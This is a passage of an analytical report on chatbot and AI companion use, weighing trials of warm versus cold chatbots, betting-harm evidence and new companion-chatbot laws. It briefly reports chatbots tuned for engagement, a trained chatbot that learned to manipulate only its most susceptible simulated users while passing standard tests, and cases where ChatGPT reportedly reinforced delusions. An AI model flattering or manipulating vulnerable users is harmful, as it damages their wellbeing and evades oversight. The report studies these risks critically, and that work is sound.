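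The researchers interpret these results as wanting increasing without a matching increase in liking, as Berridge and Robinson proposed for addiction. The evidence for this is mixed. They measured wanting by how sad people felt when each week's conversations ended. This sadness rose among users of every version, including the cold ones, and most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. People can be sad that something is ending without feeling compelled to continue it.

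The researchers also sorted participants by the direction of their own trends. For 23 percent, sadness rose while liking fell, a pattern the paper treats as a sign of dependency. But liking fell for 41 percent of all participants and sadness rose for 68 percent. If the two trends had nothing to do with each other, the share with both would be:

0.41 × 0.68 ≈ 28 percent

The actual share is lower, so wanting and liking usually moved together. The classification also ignores the size of each change, so a slight drop in liking and a slight rise in sadness are enough to put someone in the group.

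Comparing the randomly assigned groups is more convincing, because the approaching end of the study affected everyone. The dependency pattern was about 4 percentage points more common with warm chatbots than with cold ones. It was about 9 points more common among people who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot than among those who discussed policy with a cold one. That is about one extra case for every 11 people, though these may be mild.

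To avoid relying only on ratings, the researchers let participants choose at the end of the study between saying goodbye to the chatbot, which took unpaid time, and leaving at once. In all, 44 percent said goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness than those who didn't. The paper describes people as twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single session, but this is based on an odds ratio of 2.02. If 44 percent said goodbye after a month, that ratio implies about 28 percent after one session, so people were roughly one and a half times as likely. The two trials recruited participants separately, so the difference may not come entirely from the extra conversations.

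Warm chatbots did not get significantly more goodbyes than cold ones overall, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest version. Some of them regretted it, and about 16 percent felt more negative about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 percent for the other versions. People could have said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity as well as attachment.

### Mental health after four weeks

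Participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact before and after the month. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into an emotional health score and a social health score, and they report differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. Emotional health was the same for users of warm and cold chatbots, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way. Social health was 0.04 standard deviations higher with warm chatbots, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

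These results are precise enough to rule out all but a very small average benefit or harm from warmth. They don't show how using a chatbot compares with not using one, because everyone in the main trial talked to one. To estimate that, the researchers compared the main trial with the single-session trial, although people had not been randomly assigned to one trial or the other. People who had discussed personal matters for a month were no better off emotionally than people who had used the chatbot once. People who had discussed policy were better off by 0.09 standard deviations, but the size of that difference is doubtful because the paper's margin of error, 0.08 to 0.25, doesn't fit the estimate.

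In the main trial, people who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Talking about their problems every day may have brought those problems to mind just before they answered a questionnaire about mood. Debating policy may also have been a better use of ten minutes. The researchers prefer a version of the second explanation and describe the emotional conversations as a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm.

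Warm chatbots improved people's mood right after a conversation by 2.5 points more than cold ones on a 100-point scale, but the improvement shrank over the month. The effect on beliefs was larger. On a scale from tool to friend, people rated warm chatbots 14 points closer to a friend than they rated cold ones, and they became somewhat more inclined to think that AI systems in general are conscious.

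### Trials of ChatGPT and Replika

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by researchers from MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. An early version of the paper reported some differences between these groups, but in a revised version, neither the type of chatbot nor the topic had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

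Participants became slightly less lonely over the month and socialized slightly less with other people. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so nobody can tell whether ChatGPT contributed to either change.

The result that attracted most attention was that people who talked to the chatbot for longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Average daily use ranged from about 1 to 28 minutes. But the associations were small, and participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led some of them to talk more. Comparing bettors with non-bettors has the same weakness.

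*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 Americans either to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play New York Times word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. The Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three.

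The trial had 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, which is large for a few hours of conversation. Its null result is therefore much weaker evidence than the one from Kirk and colleagues. The trial also found no sign that the more vulnerable participants were affected more strongly, but only 31 of the Replika users were in that group.

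Four weeks after the study ended, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had kept doing their daily task by choice. Among those who answered, 14 of 65 had kept using Replika, and six were still using it at the time of the survey. In the other group, 40 of 65 had kept playing the word games. For the average person without a prior interest in companion apps, Replika was therefore less habit-forming than word games. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike also reported more positive effects on their relationships, but these were their own judgments, and the separate measure of social health showed no such pattern.

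### When chatbots help

The clearest benefits are short-term. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily eased loneliness, apparently because people felt heard. It helped more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The review also describes a six-week study in which college students given a wellness companion had better emotional wellbeing than students without one.

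A trial at the University of British Columbia produced a less favorable result. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting an assigned fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI friend, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9 percent among those who texted a person and by about 2 percent in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The review on companions notes that the students who texted each other had also met briefly in person, which may have helped. First-year students can also become real friends with a texting partner, unlike strangers in an online experiment.

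Chatbots can also encourage contact between people. *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* (Association for Psychological Science, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who prepared for it with an AI were more likely to go through with it than those who used the AI for something unrelated. Guingrich and Graziano summarize a five-week study of 149 people in which those who talked to a chatbot socially each day grew more attached to it but not more dependent on it, and came to enjoy other people's company more.

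Older people may benefit too, but the evidence is thinner. Fortune (2026) mentions a New York pilot program in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and loneliness declined. As with self-exclusion, people tend to join such programs when their problems are worst, so a decline alone is weak evidence that the chatbot helped.

### Studies that follow users for a year

None of these trials lasted longer than six weeks. Longer studies observe people who chose to use chatbots, rather than people randomly assigned to use them.

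Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year. People who felt emotionally isolated later used chatbots more for company, and people who used chatbots more for company felt more isolated four months later. The second link appeared only on a single question about isolation, and chatbot use did not predict a decline on a broader measure of social connection. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. Using earlier answers to predict later ones helps show which came first, but a bereavement or a move to a new city could still cause both the chatbot use and the isolation.

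*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) applies difference-in-differences to social media posts, comparing companion users with similar people before and after the users started. The results were mixed, but users wrote more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts afterwards. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. That is hard to defend here, since people may well download a companion because their lives have started to go wrong. It is easier to defend for sports betting, since states don't legalize it because their residents are about to fall behind on their car loans.

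The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. A quarter of those who returned had stopped using the app. Among the 331 who still used it, the number who described the chatbot in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later. But people who were still using the app intensively at that point had lower wellbeing, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had felt at the start.

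Zhang and colleagues conclude that less time with other people mainly explains this link. Their own estimates suggest that it explains only a small part. A user one standard deviation above average in intensity of use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person, and each standard deviation of time in person went with about 0.14 more wellbeing:

0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02

The part of the link not explained by time spent with people in person was 0.06. It was not statistically significant, but it was about three times as large as the part that was explained by time in person. The study measured time in person only at the second survey, so it can't show whether chatbots displaced friends or people with fewer friends used chatbots more.

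People who used the app more intensively at the start were less likely to answer the second survey, as were people with higher wellbeing. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but they could not find out what had happened to the heaviest users who dropped out. Those people may have been doing badly, or may have grown bored and left.

### Heavy users and the limits of short trials

As in the credit studies, a small average effect can hide severe harm to a few people. If a warm chatbot lowered the emotional health of 1 percent of users by one standard deviation, the average would fall by 0.01 standard deviations. The margin of error in the main trial by Kirk and colleagues was five times that. About 800 people in the trial talked to a warm version, so 1 percent would be about eight people. Even if 5 percent had been harmed this much, the result might still have looked like no effect.

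Paying participants also limits what these trials can show. Kirk and colleagues paid people for sessions of a fixed length, so nobody could lose control of how much they used the chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano paid bonuses for taking part every day, and most of their participants stopped using Replika once the payments ended. A betting trial designed this way would give randomly chosen people a small stake each day for a month, and it would reveal little about the customers who supply most of a sportsbook's revenue. Such trials can also miss benefits, since a very isolated person might gain more from a chatbot than the average volunteer.

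Outside experiments, most people used ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Researchers at OpenAI and MIT found this by running automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for signs such as loneliness or affection towards the chatbot (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). They compared a random sample of voice mode users with about 6,000 heavy users, each of whom had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day.

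In the 4,076 survey responses, the heavy users were slightly more likely than the random sample to call ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did. The survey probably missed some of the most relevant users, because it appeared only on the website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones. Both the usage data and the ChatGPT trial linked heavy use to more emotional dependence and less contact with other people among the heaviest tenth of users, but neither can show whether the heavy use came first.

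The sample of 6,000 heavy users can't be used to estimate how common heavy use is, because the researchers chose them by rank. A survey that Kirk and colleagues ran before their main trial gives a better idea. A third of participants had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social contact in the past year, 8 percent did so weekly and 4 percent daily. Only 5 percent had used an app designed for companionship, and most used general chatbots such as ChatGPT. The true shares may be lower, since the participants came from a paid-survey website and are probably more at ease with new technology than most adults.

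Millions of people use chatbots for companionship every day, but they are too small a share of users for these trials to study. Four percent of 2,028 people is about 80, or 16 for each strength of the steering vector. Severe harm could be much rarer. If it affected one user in a thousand, a trial of this size would include about two such people, while a service with a billion users would have a million.

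## Which parts of the betting evidence apply to AI

Trials of chatbots can't settle whether heavy use severely harms a few people, so some researchers draw on evidence from older products that companies designed for heavy use. They usually choose social media, but the effects of sports betting have been measured better, because researchers could use credit reports to compare states that legalized it with states that hadn't. The table compares betting apps with chatbots at each step from access to harm.

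| Link | Betting apps | Chatbots and AI companions | Does the betting evidence apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant access | Bets from home at any hour | Conversation at any hour, often free | Yes, but nobody knows how much access adds |
| Optimization on behavior | Operators test features on customers | Some companies choose replies or versions by how much people use them | Only to those products |
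| Personalization | Offers and limits for each customer | Every reply | Probably, but the AI evidence is from simulations |
| Heavy users | The top 1% of accounts supply a third of revenue | A few users have a disproportionate share of emotional conversations | Partly |
| Revenue from heavy use | Customers' losses are the operator's income | A cost under flat subscriptions, income from in-app purchases | Depends on how the company charges |
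| Measurable loss | Dollars and missed payments | No common record | No |
| Harm to others | Violence after unexpected losses | Reports of individual cases | Unknown |
| Benefits to ordinary users | Mainly entertainment | Practical help, advice and company | No, the benefits are probably larger |

### The case for expecting the same pattern

Mahari and Pataranutaporn (2024), in *We need to prepare for 'addictive intelligence'*, point out that novels, television and social media are limited by what people can produce, while generative AI can make endless material to suit one person's tastes. Chatbots also tend to reflect what users want, so someone who hopes for a caring companion will usually get one. Mahari and Pataranutaporn worry that people who receive affection without having to give any may lose the ability to deal with other humans. They expect companies to encourage this, because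 the same incentives led internet platforms to adopt "dark patterns", designs that benefit the company at the user's expense.

In *A Liability Framework for AI Companions*, Gordon-Tapiero accepts that companions offer friendship and practical help, but argues that their makers design them to foster dependence and that the most vulnerable users suffer most. She proposes that courts treat such a design as a product defect. She adds in a TechRadar interview, *Regulation by litigation is often overlooked as a regulatory tool*, that designers can draw on decades of research into making computers appealing and empathetic.

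The betting evidence supports the part of this argument about incentives. Sportsbooks had good reason to encourage heavy use, and after legalization, debts and calls for help rose, most among young men and people already short of money. But studies of legalization can't separate the effect of tuning the apps from the effect of access to betting. Much of the harm also came from losing money. The evidence is strongest there, but that part applies less to most chatbots, whose users pay a small fixed fee or nothing.

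Nobody can use the betting studies to predict how many people chatbots will harm, because a free conversation can't make someone miss a car payment the way a lost bet can. Roughly five to ten of every 100 new bettors fell seriously behind on a debt. Applying that rate to ChatGPT's billion weekly users would give 50 to 100 million people, but that isn't a valid estimate of the harm from chatbots.

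### Access, tuning and personalization

Chatbots are at least as easy to reach as betting apps, and users don't have to wait for a game. Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) lists constant availability, emotional mimicry and perfect recall as traits that make AI companions comforting and make people depend on them. Chatbots have no equivalent of a retail betting counter, so researchers can't make even the rough comparison they made for betting.

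Optimization links the betting evidence to AI only where a company selects models that people use more. Chai did this, and so did OpenAI with its April 2025 update, if the employees who spoke to the New York Times are right. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. A sportsbook has no reason to see lower stakes that way, since it earns nothing more from a satisfied customer who stops betting.

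Personalization may be more powerful in chatbots than in betting apps. A sportsbook has to infer a customer's weaknesses from deposits and bets, while people often tell a chatbot about their fears and relationships. Either kind of company could use this information to protect people or to exploit them. A researcher quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI tools offer earlier detection of problem gambling* warns that models built to detect risky gambling could also find the customers who respond most to promotions. When Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on feedback from simulated users, it learned to single out the 2 percent who were susceptible. It is unknown whether commercial chatbots do this to real people.

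### Who profits from heavy use

A bettor's loss is the sportsbook's income, so the heaviest losers are its best customers. A company that sells flat subscriptions has the opposite problem:

monthly profit per user = fee − (messages × cost per message)

Suppose the fee is $20 a month and each message costs the company 1 cent. The company makes $17 a month from someone who sends 300 messages and loses $10 on someone who sends 3,000.

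In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because people used it more than expected (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2025, *Sam Altman says he’s losing money on OpenAI’s $200-per-month subscriptions*). The research firm SemiAnalysis found that heavy ChatGPT and Claude users were still getting far more computing power than they paid for (Caswell 2026, *The math doesn't work*). AI companies cap how much these customers can use. TechRadar's *I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!* describes ChatGPT Plus subscribers quickly using up new limits. Sportsbooks, by contrast, limit winning customers and send bonuses to losing ones.

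This difference is weaker for the users of most concern. The most expensive subscribers are probably running long coding or research jobs, whereas a lonely person exchanging short messages uses little computing power. At a tenth of a cent per message, the user who sends 3,000 a month brings in a profit of $17 and may also be the least likely to cancel.

Advertising changes the calculation further, because income then grows with use:

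profit per user = messages × (ad income per message − cost per message)

If ads earn more than the messages cost, every extra message adds to profit. By October 2026 OpenAI was selling ads in 83 countries to more than 100,000 advertisers, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Current prices may not last. Rijo (2026) estimates in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* that a click would have to cost about $0.26 to give advertisers the same return as Google, while one account paid $1.72. If the price fell from $1.72 to $0.26, income per click would drop by 85 percent.

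OpenAI's ad policy also weakens the incentive in some sensitive cases. When it announced the ads, OpenAI said it would not show them near conversations about mental health or to users it believes are under 18. An adult who chats for hours about everyday topics would still see them.

Dedicated companion apps resemble betting apps most closely. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) tested five popular apps with a fixed script and recorded 276 possible dark patterns. All five sold an in-app currency, which makes it harder for users to see how much real money they are spending. Three gave users currency for opening the app each day, and two gave it for turning on notifications. HiWaifu played a full-screen video ad whenever the user opened a chat. Linky had slot machine games and let users spend currency on randomly drawn cards, so some of its income comes from something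 very close to gambling.

The researchers used each app only briefly, so they could describe its features but not how people respond to them. They also had no revenue records. Companion apps have no public figure like the one for British betting accounts, so outsiders can't tell whether these companies depend on a few heavy spenders.

### Harm without a credit file

Banks and credit bureaus record much of what betting does to a household, but nobody keeps a similar record of the sleep or friendships that people lose to a chatbot. *Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* argues that companion AI needs its own theory of harm, and proposes studying how companies make money from intimate relationships.

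There is also no agreed diagnosis of chatbot addiction. *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) identifies at least four questionnaires for "ChatGPT addiction", all based on the criteria for drug addiction. It argues that researchers should call a behavior addictive only if there is convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and trouble functioning, and that studies of chatbots have not provided it. Someone who uses ChatGPT all day at work might report that it is always on their mind and that they would feel lost without it. These answers resemble signs of addiction, but they may only reflect how useful the person finds it.

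In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 334 Reddit posts and comments about addictive use. Some people described conflicts with the rest of their lives and failed attempts to quit. The researchers sorted the cases into escapist role-play, attachment to a companion, and endless questioning on one subject after another. Because they searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", the posts are evidence that some people feel addicted but can't be used to estimate how many. The researchers call such cases relatively rare.

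Their explanation also differs from the usual one for gambling. They trace dependence to the "AI Genie", the experience of getting exactly what one wants with almost no effort, whereas gamblers respond to unpredictable rewards and try to win back losses. People may still find it hard to stop using a product that reliably pleases them, but betting research gives little guidance on how often that happens.

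There is even less evidence of harm to other people. Researchers used upset losses in football, which are nearly random, to study domestic violence, but there is no obvious equivalent for studying chatbots. Rauh and colleagues cite press reports that ChatGPT reinforced delusions in cases that ended in suicide and murder. A list of cases can't show how much chatbots raise the risk, although transcripts can show what a chatbot contributed to one death. At the suicide rate in Taylor and colleagues' comparison states, about 18,000 of every 100 million people would die by suicide each year, and many of them would have used a popular chatbot recently even if chatbots had no effect.

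### What ordinary users gain

Most bettors get entertainment for their money. Chatbots can entertain too, but people also use them to get things done. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports OpenAI data in which work makes up about a third of consumer requests and advice has overtaken writing. By contrast, Mahari and Pataranutaporn found that sexual role-play was the second most common use in a million ChatGPT conversations. The two sources may cover different users, though the usage study by Phang and colleagues also points to mostly practical use.

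Constant access can be a benefit. The Bennett School cites British health service figures showing that 16,522 people had waited more than 18 months for mental health treatment, compared with 2,059 for physical treatment. A chatbot may be a poor substitute for a therapist, but some of these people would otherwise get no help.

Heavy use means different things for the two products. The average bettor loses money on every extra dollar staked at a sportsbook, while ten hours with a chatbot could be a wasted day or a finished project. But a useful chatbot can still do harm. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, 2026) found that Reddit users who treated an AI as a coach or guardian described practical benefits, but also more often described damage to their daily lives and relationships.

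### How an average can hide severe harm

Suppose a country has a million adults and 300,000 of them use chatbots. Suppose also that chatbots lower the wellbeing of 1 percent of users by 20 points on a 100-point scale and slightly help the rest.

| Group | People | Change in wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Severely harmed users | 3,000 | −20 |
| Other users | 297,000 | +0.5 |
| Non-users | 700,000 | 0 |

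The average change among users is:

(0.01 × −20) + (0.99 × 0.5) ≈ +0.3 points

The average across all adults is about +0.1. A researcher who looked only at averages would correctly conclude that chatbots had done a little good overall, but would miss 3,000 people whose lives had become much worse.

Even without the small benefit to other users, the harm would be hard to detect because average wellbeing among users would fall by only 0.2 points. If wellbeing scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a trial would need almost 160,000 people in each of two groups to detect that fall reliably. That is more than 150 times as many people as took part in the main trial by Kirk and colleagues.

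Counting people in severe distress works better than averaging scores. If 5 percent of people would be in severe distress without chatbots, and chatbots raise the share among users to 6 percent, a trial would need about 8,000 people per group to detect the difference. Such a trial would still be far larger than any so far, and its participants would have to use chatbots as freely as they do in ordinary life.

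The hypothetical harm affects 0.3 percent of all adults, almost the same as the 0.31-percentage-point rise in delinquency that Goss and Mangrum found after states legalized online betting. They could detect a rise that small because credit bureaus record missed payments for most adults, and because many adults lived in places without legal betting. Studies of chatbots have no comparable records of harm and no similarly large group of adults without access.

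### Why there is no clean comparison group

States launched online betting one at a time over seven years. According to Shen and colleagues, ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, TikTok in nine months, and Instagram in two and a half years. Governments didn't introduce chatbots place by place, so researchers can only compare places where people adopted them faster with places where they adopted them more slowly.

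Suppose that 40 percent of adults in one region use chatbots and 35 percent in another, and that chatbots severely harm 1 percent of users in both. Chatbots then severely harm 0.40 percent of adults in the first region and 0.35 percent in the second. A difference-in-differences comparison of the two regions would estimate an effect of only 0.05 percentage points, an eighth of the true harm in the first region.

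Researchers could correct for this by dividing by the 5-point gap in use:

0.05 ÷ 0.05 = 1 percent of users

The division gives the right answer, but it also multiplies the margin of error by 20. With Goss and Mangrum's margin of about 0.2 points, the estimate would be 1 percent, plus or minus 4 points. That margin would be acceptable in a betting study because the estimated harm was about 10 points per new bettor. The regions would also have to be alike in other ways, but places that adopt technology quickly tend to be younger and richer.

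Comparing users with non-users is no easier. In a survey cited by Rauh and colleagues, 72 percent of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once and 52 percent used one regularly. The minority who never have probably differ from the rest in how lonely they are or how strict their parents are. Demanuele and Arai note in *AI companions* that social media companies are building companions into their platforms, so even people who avoid companion apps may encounter one. Most of the betting evidence is also about adults, so we can learn little from it about how teenagers would respond.

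Dedicated companion apps have spread less widely among adults. Few of the British adults Kirk and colleagues surveyed had used one, so many non-users remain. But the number of active apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 337 by July 2025, and anyone with a phone can download most of them. Most non-users have therefore chosen not to use them, whereas Texans lacked legal betting apps because their state had not legalized them.

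## Rules for AI companions and how their effects could be measured

American states are regulating chatbots one at a time, though chatbots were not introduced that way. New York's law on AI companions took effect on November 5, 2025, and California's followed in January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025). By June 2026, MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) listed eleven states with such laws. Most of the rules resemble measures that governments have already tried on gamblers, so the gambling evidence gives a rough idea of their likely effects.

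| Rule for chatbots | Closest gambling measure | What the gambling evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that the user is talking to AI or should take a break | Brief warning messages | Little or no effect |
| Default time limits | Dutch deposit thresholds | Less heavy use of each app, partly offset by use of others |
| Notifications off by default | Opting out of marketing messages | Somewhat less use |
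| Bans on flattery, rewards and pleas to stay | Ban on banknotes in slot machines | Less heavy use, if regulators can enforce the ban |
| Age checks | Prohibition | Less use, with some movement to unregulated services |

### Reminders

New York's first rule, in New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), requires operators to tell users when a conversation starts that they are not communicating with a human. Operators need not give this opening notice more than once a day, but they must repeat it at least every three hours if the conversation continues. California's SB 243, in California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires a reminder every three hours only for users the operator knows are minors, and the reminder must also suggest a break. Connecticut and Washington require reminders every hour for minors and every three hours for adults.

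Most people will never see a three-hour reminder, since even the heaviest users in the four-week ChatGPT trial averaged under half an hour a day. A teenager who chats for 50 minutes five times a day might not see one either, because SB 243 does not define when a pause ends a "continuing" interaction, as FPF's *The Rest of the West* (2026) points out.

The message may have little effect even on people who see it. The Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn't noticed* (2025) argues that people can know they are talking to code and still have the same experience. The British adults in the trial by Kirk and colleagues had signed up to talk to a chatbot, yet they rated the warm versions as closer to a friend.

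### Limits on time and design

California went much further in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

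Most duties in *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) start on July 1, 2027. By default, users under 18 will get at most one hour per session and two hours a day. Push notifications will be off, and so will the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and 17. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, expressing romantic interest in a child or excessively flattering a child.

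Defaults are probably the most promising part of these rules. A similar default led Dutch gamblers to choose lower deposit limits, even though they only had to contact the operator to change it. A California teenager will need a parent's help, which is a bigger obstacle. But the two-hour limit covers only chatbots under one operator's control, so a child with accounts at three companies could chat for six hours. Some Dutch gamblers got around their limits in the same way.

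Washington and Oregon will also regulate design from January 1, 2027. Washington's law bars techniques that prolong minors' use, including excessive praise and requests for gifts to keep a relationship going, while Oregon's mainly targets rewards for using the chatbot. New York's governor signed a second law in October that adds restrictions from the same day (LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The bill lists 12 "unsafe" features that operators may not offer to minors, including flattery and the use of personal information that the child shared more than 12 hours earlier (New York State Senate, 2026). It applies to any generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, so it covers general chatbots as well as companions.

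Norway's ban on banknotes in slot machines was simple to check, because inspectors could see whether a machine took them. A limit on flattery by AI companions would be harder to check, because no score on a sycophancy test marks the point where friendliness becomes flattery. Regulators could set a maximum score, but in experiments by Williams and colleagues, standard tests missed a chatbot that manipulated only its most susceptible users.

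New York's list also includes replies that optimize engagement, but only when they override the chatbot's safety guardrails. A company could therefore still select replies that lengthen conversations, as Chai did, if each reply stayed within its safety rules. An early version of SB 243 was stricter and would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. The legislature dropped that clause, and neither state now forbids training a chatbot on how long people talk to it.

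Almost all of these limits protect only minors. Only in some states will an adult who talks to a companion for five hours a night see even one or two reminders.

### Age checks

Rules for minors work only if operators can tell who is a minor. New York will not let operators rely on a user's own claim to be an adult. They must offer at least one method of checking age that does not require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous. In California, operators can use an age signal from the phone's operating system or app store, or apply the children's protections to everyone.

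*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argues that age verification and blanket bans have already failed on social media. It favors parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, and warns that companies will find it hard to follow different state laws. In 2025, Newsom vetoed a bill to restrict minors' access to companions, arguing that children can't prepare for a world full of AI if the state bars them from using it.

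### Federal, European and Chinese rules

The House of Representatives voted 267 to 117 in June 2026 to pass the KIDS Act, which would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and would let states keep stronger protections (PYMNTS, 2026, *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*). A Senate committee has since advanced four bills on addictive design and chatbots (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Another Senate draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care but override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

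The European Union's AI Act bans systems that manipulate people, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers adults too, but a regulator would have to show the harm, and there is little causal evidence. The Act's rules on emotion recognition apply only to biometric data, so they don't cover a chatbot that infers sadness from what someone types, as the Bennett School article notes.

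China has rules specifically for AI services that imitate people. Five agencies published them on April 10, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), and they took effect on July 15. Among other things, they require providers to prevent addiction and emotional dependence. The draft required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and further reminders when the provider detected signs of excessive reliance (CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*).

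### China's limits on video games

The only large test of a legal time limit on a digital product also comes from China. From November 2019 it allowed people under 18 to play online games for 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) analyzed more than 7 billion hours of play from over 2 billion accounts. After the limit began, accounts were 1.14 times as likely to be played heavily in a given week. The researchers had decided in advance to treat anything less than a twofold change as too small to matter, so they concluded that heavy play had not meaningfully changed. A further analysis of the stricter 2021 rules, which allow one hour on Fridays, weekends and holidays, did not change that conclusion.

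The main weakness is that the records did not include players' ages. Suppose minors made up a fifth of heavy players and the rule stopped every one of them. Heavy play would then fall by 20 percent, which is well short of a twofold change. Since it actually rose by 14 percent, heavy play among adults would have had to grow by:

(1.14 ÷ 0.80) − 1 ≈ 43 percent

That much growth in a short period is unlikely, so if young people made up a large share of heavy players, the limit probably did not stop most of them. If they made up only 3 percent, the study could not have shown whether the rule worked. Children may also have played on an adult's account. They could get around California's time limits the same way, and an evaluation that can't separate minors from adults would be just as hard to interpret.

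### Sudden changes in what people can use

Companies have sometimes changed their chatbots suddenly for large groups of users. In February 2023, for example, the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), another paper by De Freitas and colleagues, found that users felt their companion had become someone else, and that many mourned the old one.

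This shows that attachment can be strong, but not whether the feature was good or bad for people. Distress just after a product disappears could mean that users have lost something valuable or that they are going through withdrawal. Following people for several months could help researchers tell which, because withdrawal should fade, and people might then be better off than they were with the product.

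Replika also accidentally created a useful comparison. In March 2023 it restored the feature, but only for people who had signed up before February 1. People who joined in the last week of January should be similar to those who joined a week later, although publicity about the removal could have changed who signed up in February. With the company's records, researchers could have surveyed both groups a year later.

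Character.AI made a larger change in November 2025, when it stopped letting people under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters. Researchers could compare 17-year-olds, who lost access, with 18-year-olds, who kept it. The sample size they would need depends on whether they know who used the app. Suppose 10 percent of both ages used it regularly, 20 percent of young people are in serious distress, and losing access lowers that rate by 5 percentage points among users.

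| Who takes part | Difference to detect | People needed in each age group |
|---|---|---|
| All young people | 0.5 points | about 100,000 |
| Regular users only | 5 points | about 1,000 |

Only the company can readily identify the regular users. Even then, some of the 17-year-olds would have moved to other apps or claimed to be older, which would make the effect of losing access look smaller.

### Different start dates

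State laws allow a study design closer to the one researchers used for sports betting. The dates below come from the legal texts and a list of state AI laws from WashU Law.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 5, 2025 | New York starts reminders for all users |
| January 1, 2026 | California starts break reminders for known minors |
| January 1, 2027 | Washington's and Oregon's laws start, and New York bars 12 features for minors |
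| July 1, 2027 | California starts its time limits, and Idaho's and Nebraska's laws start |

California may also provide a test of what happens when reminders stop. SB 1119 deletes the current requirement to remind minors to take breaks and doesn't delay that change, and most California laws take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them. The requirement therefore seems to lapse for the first half of 2027, until the new rules begin. Operators might keep the reminders anyway, since other states require them.

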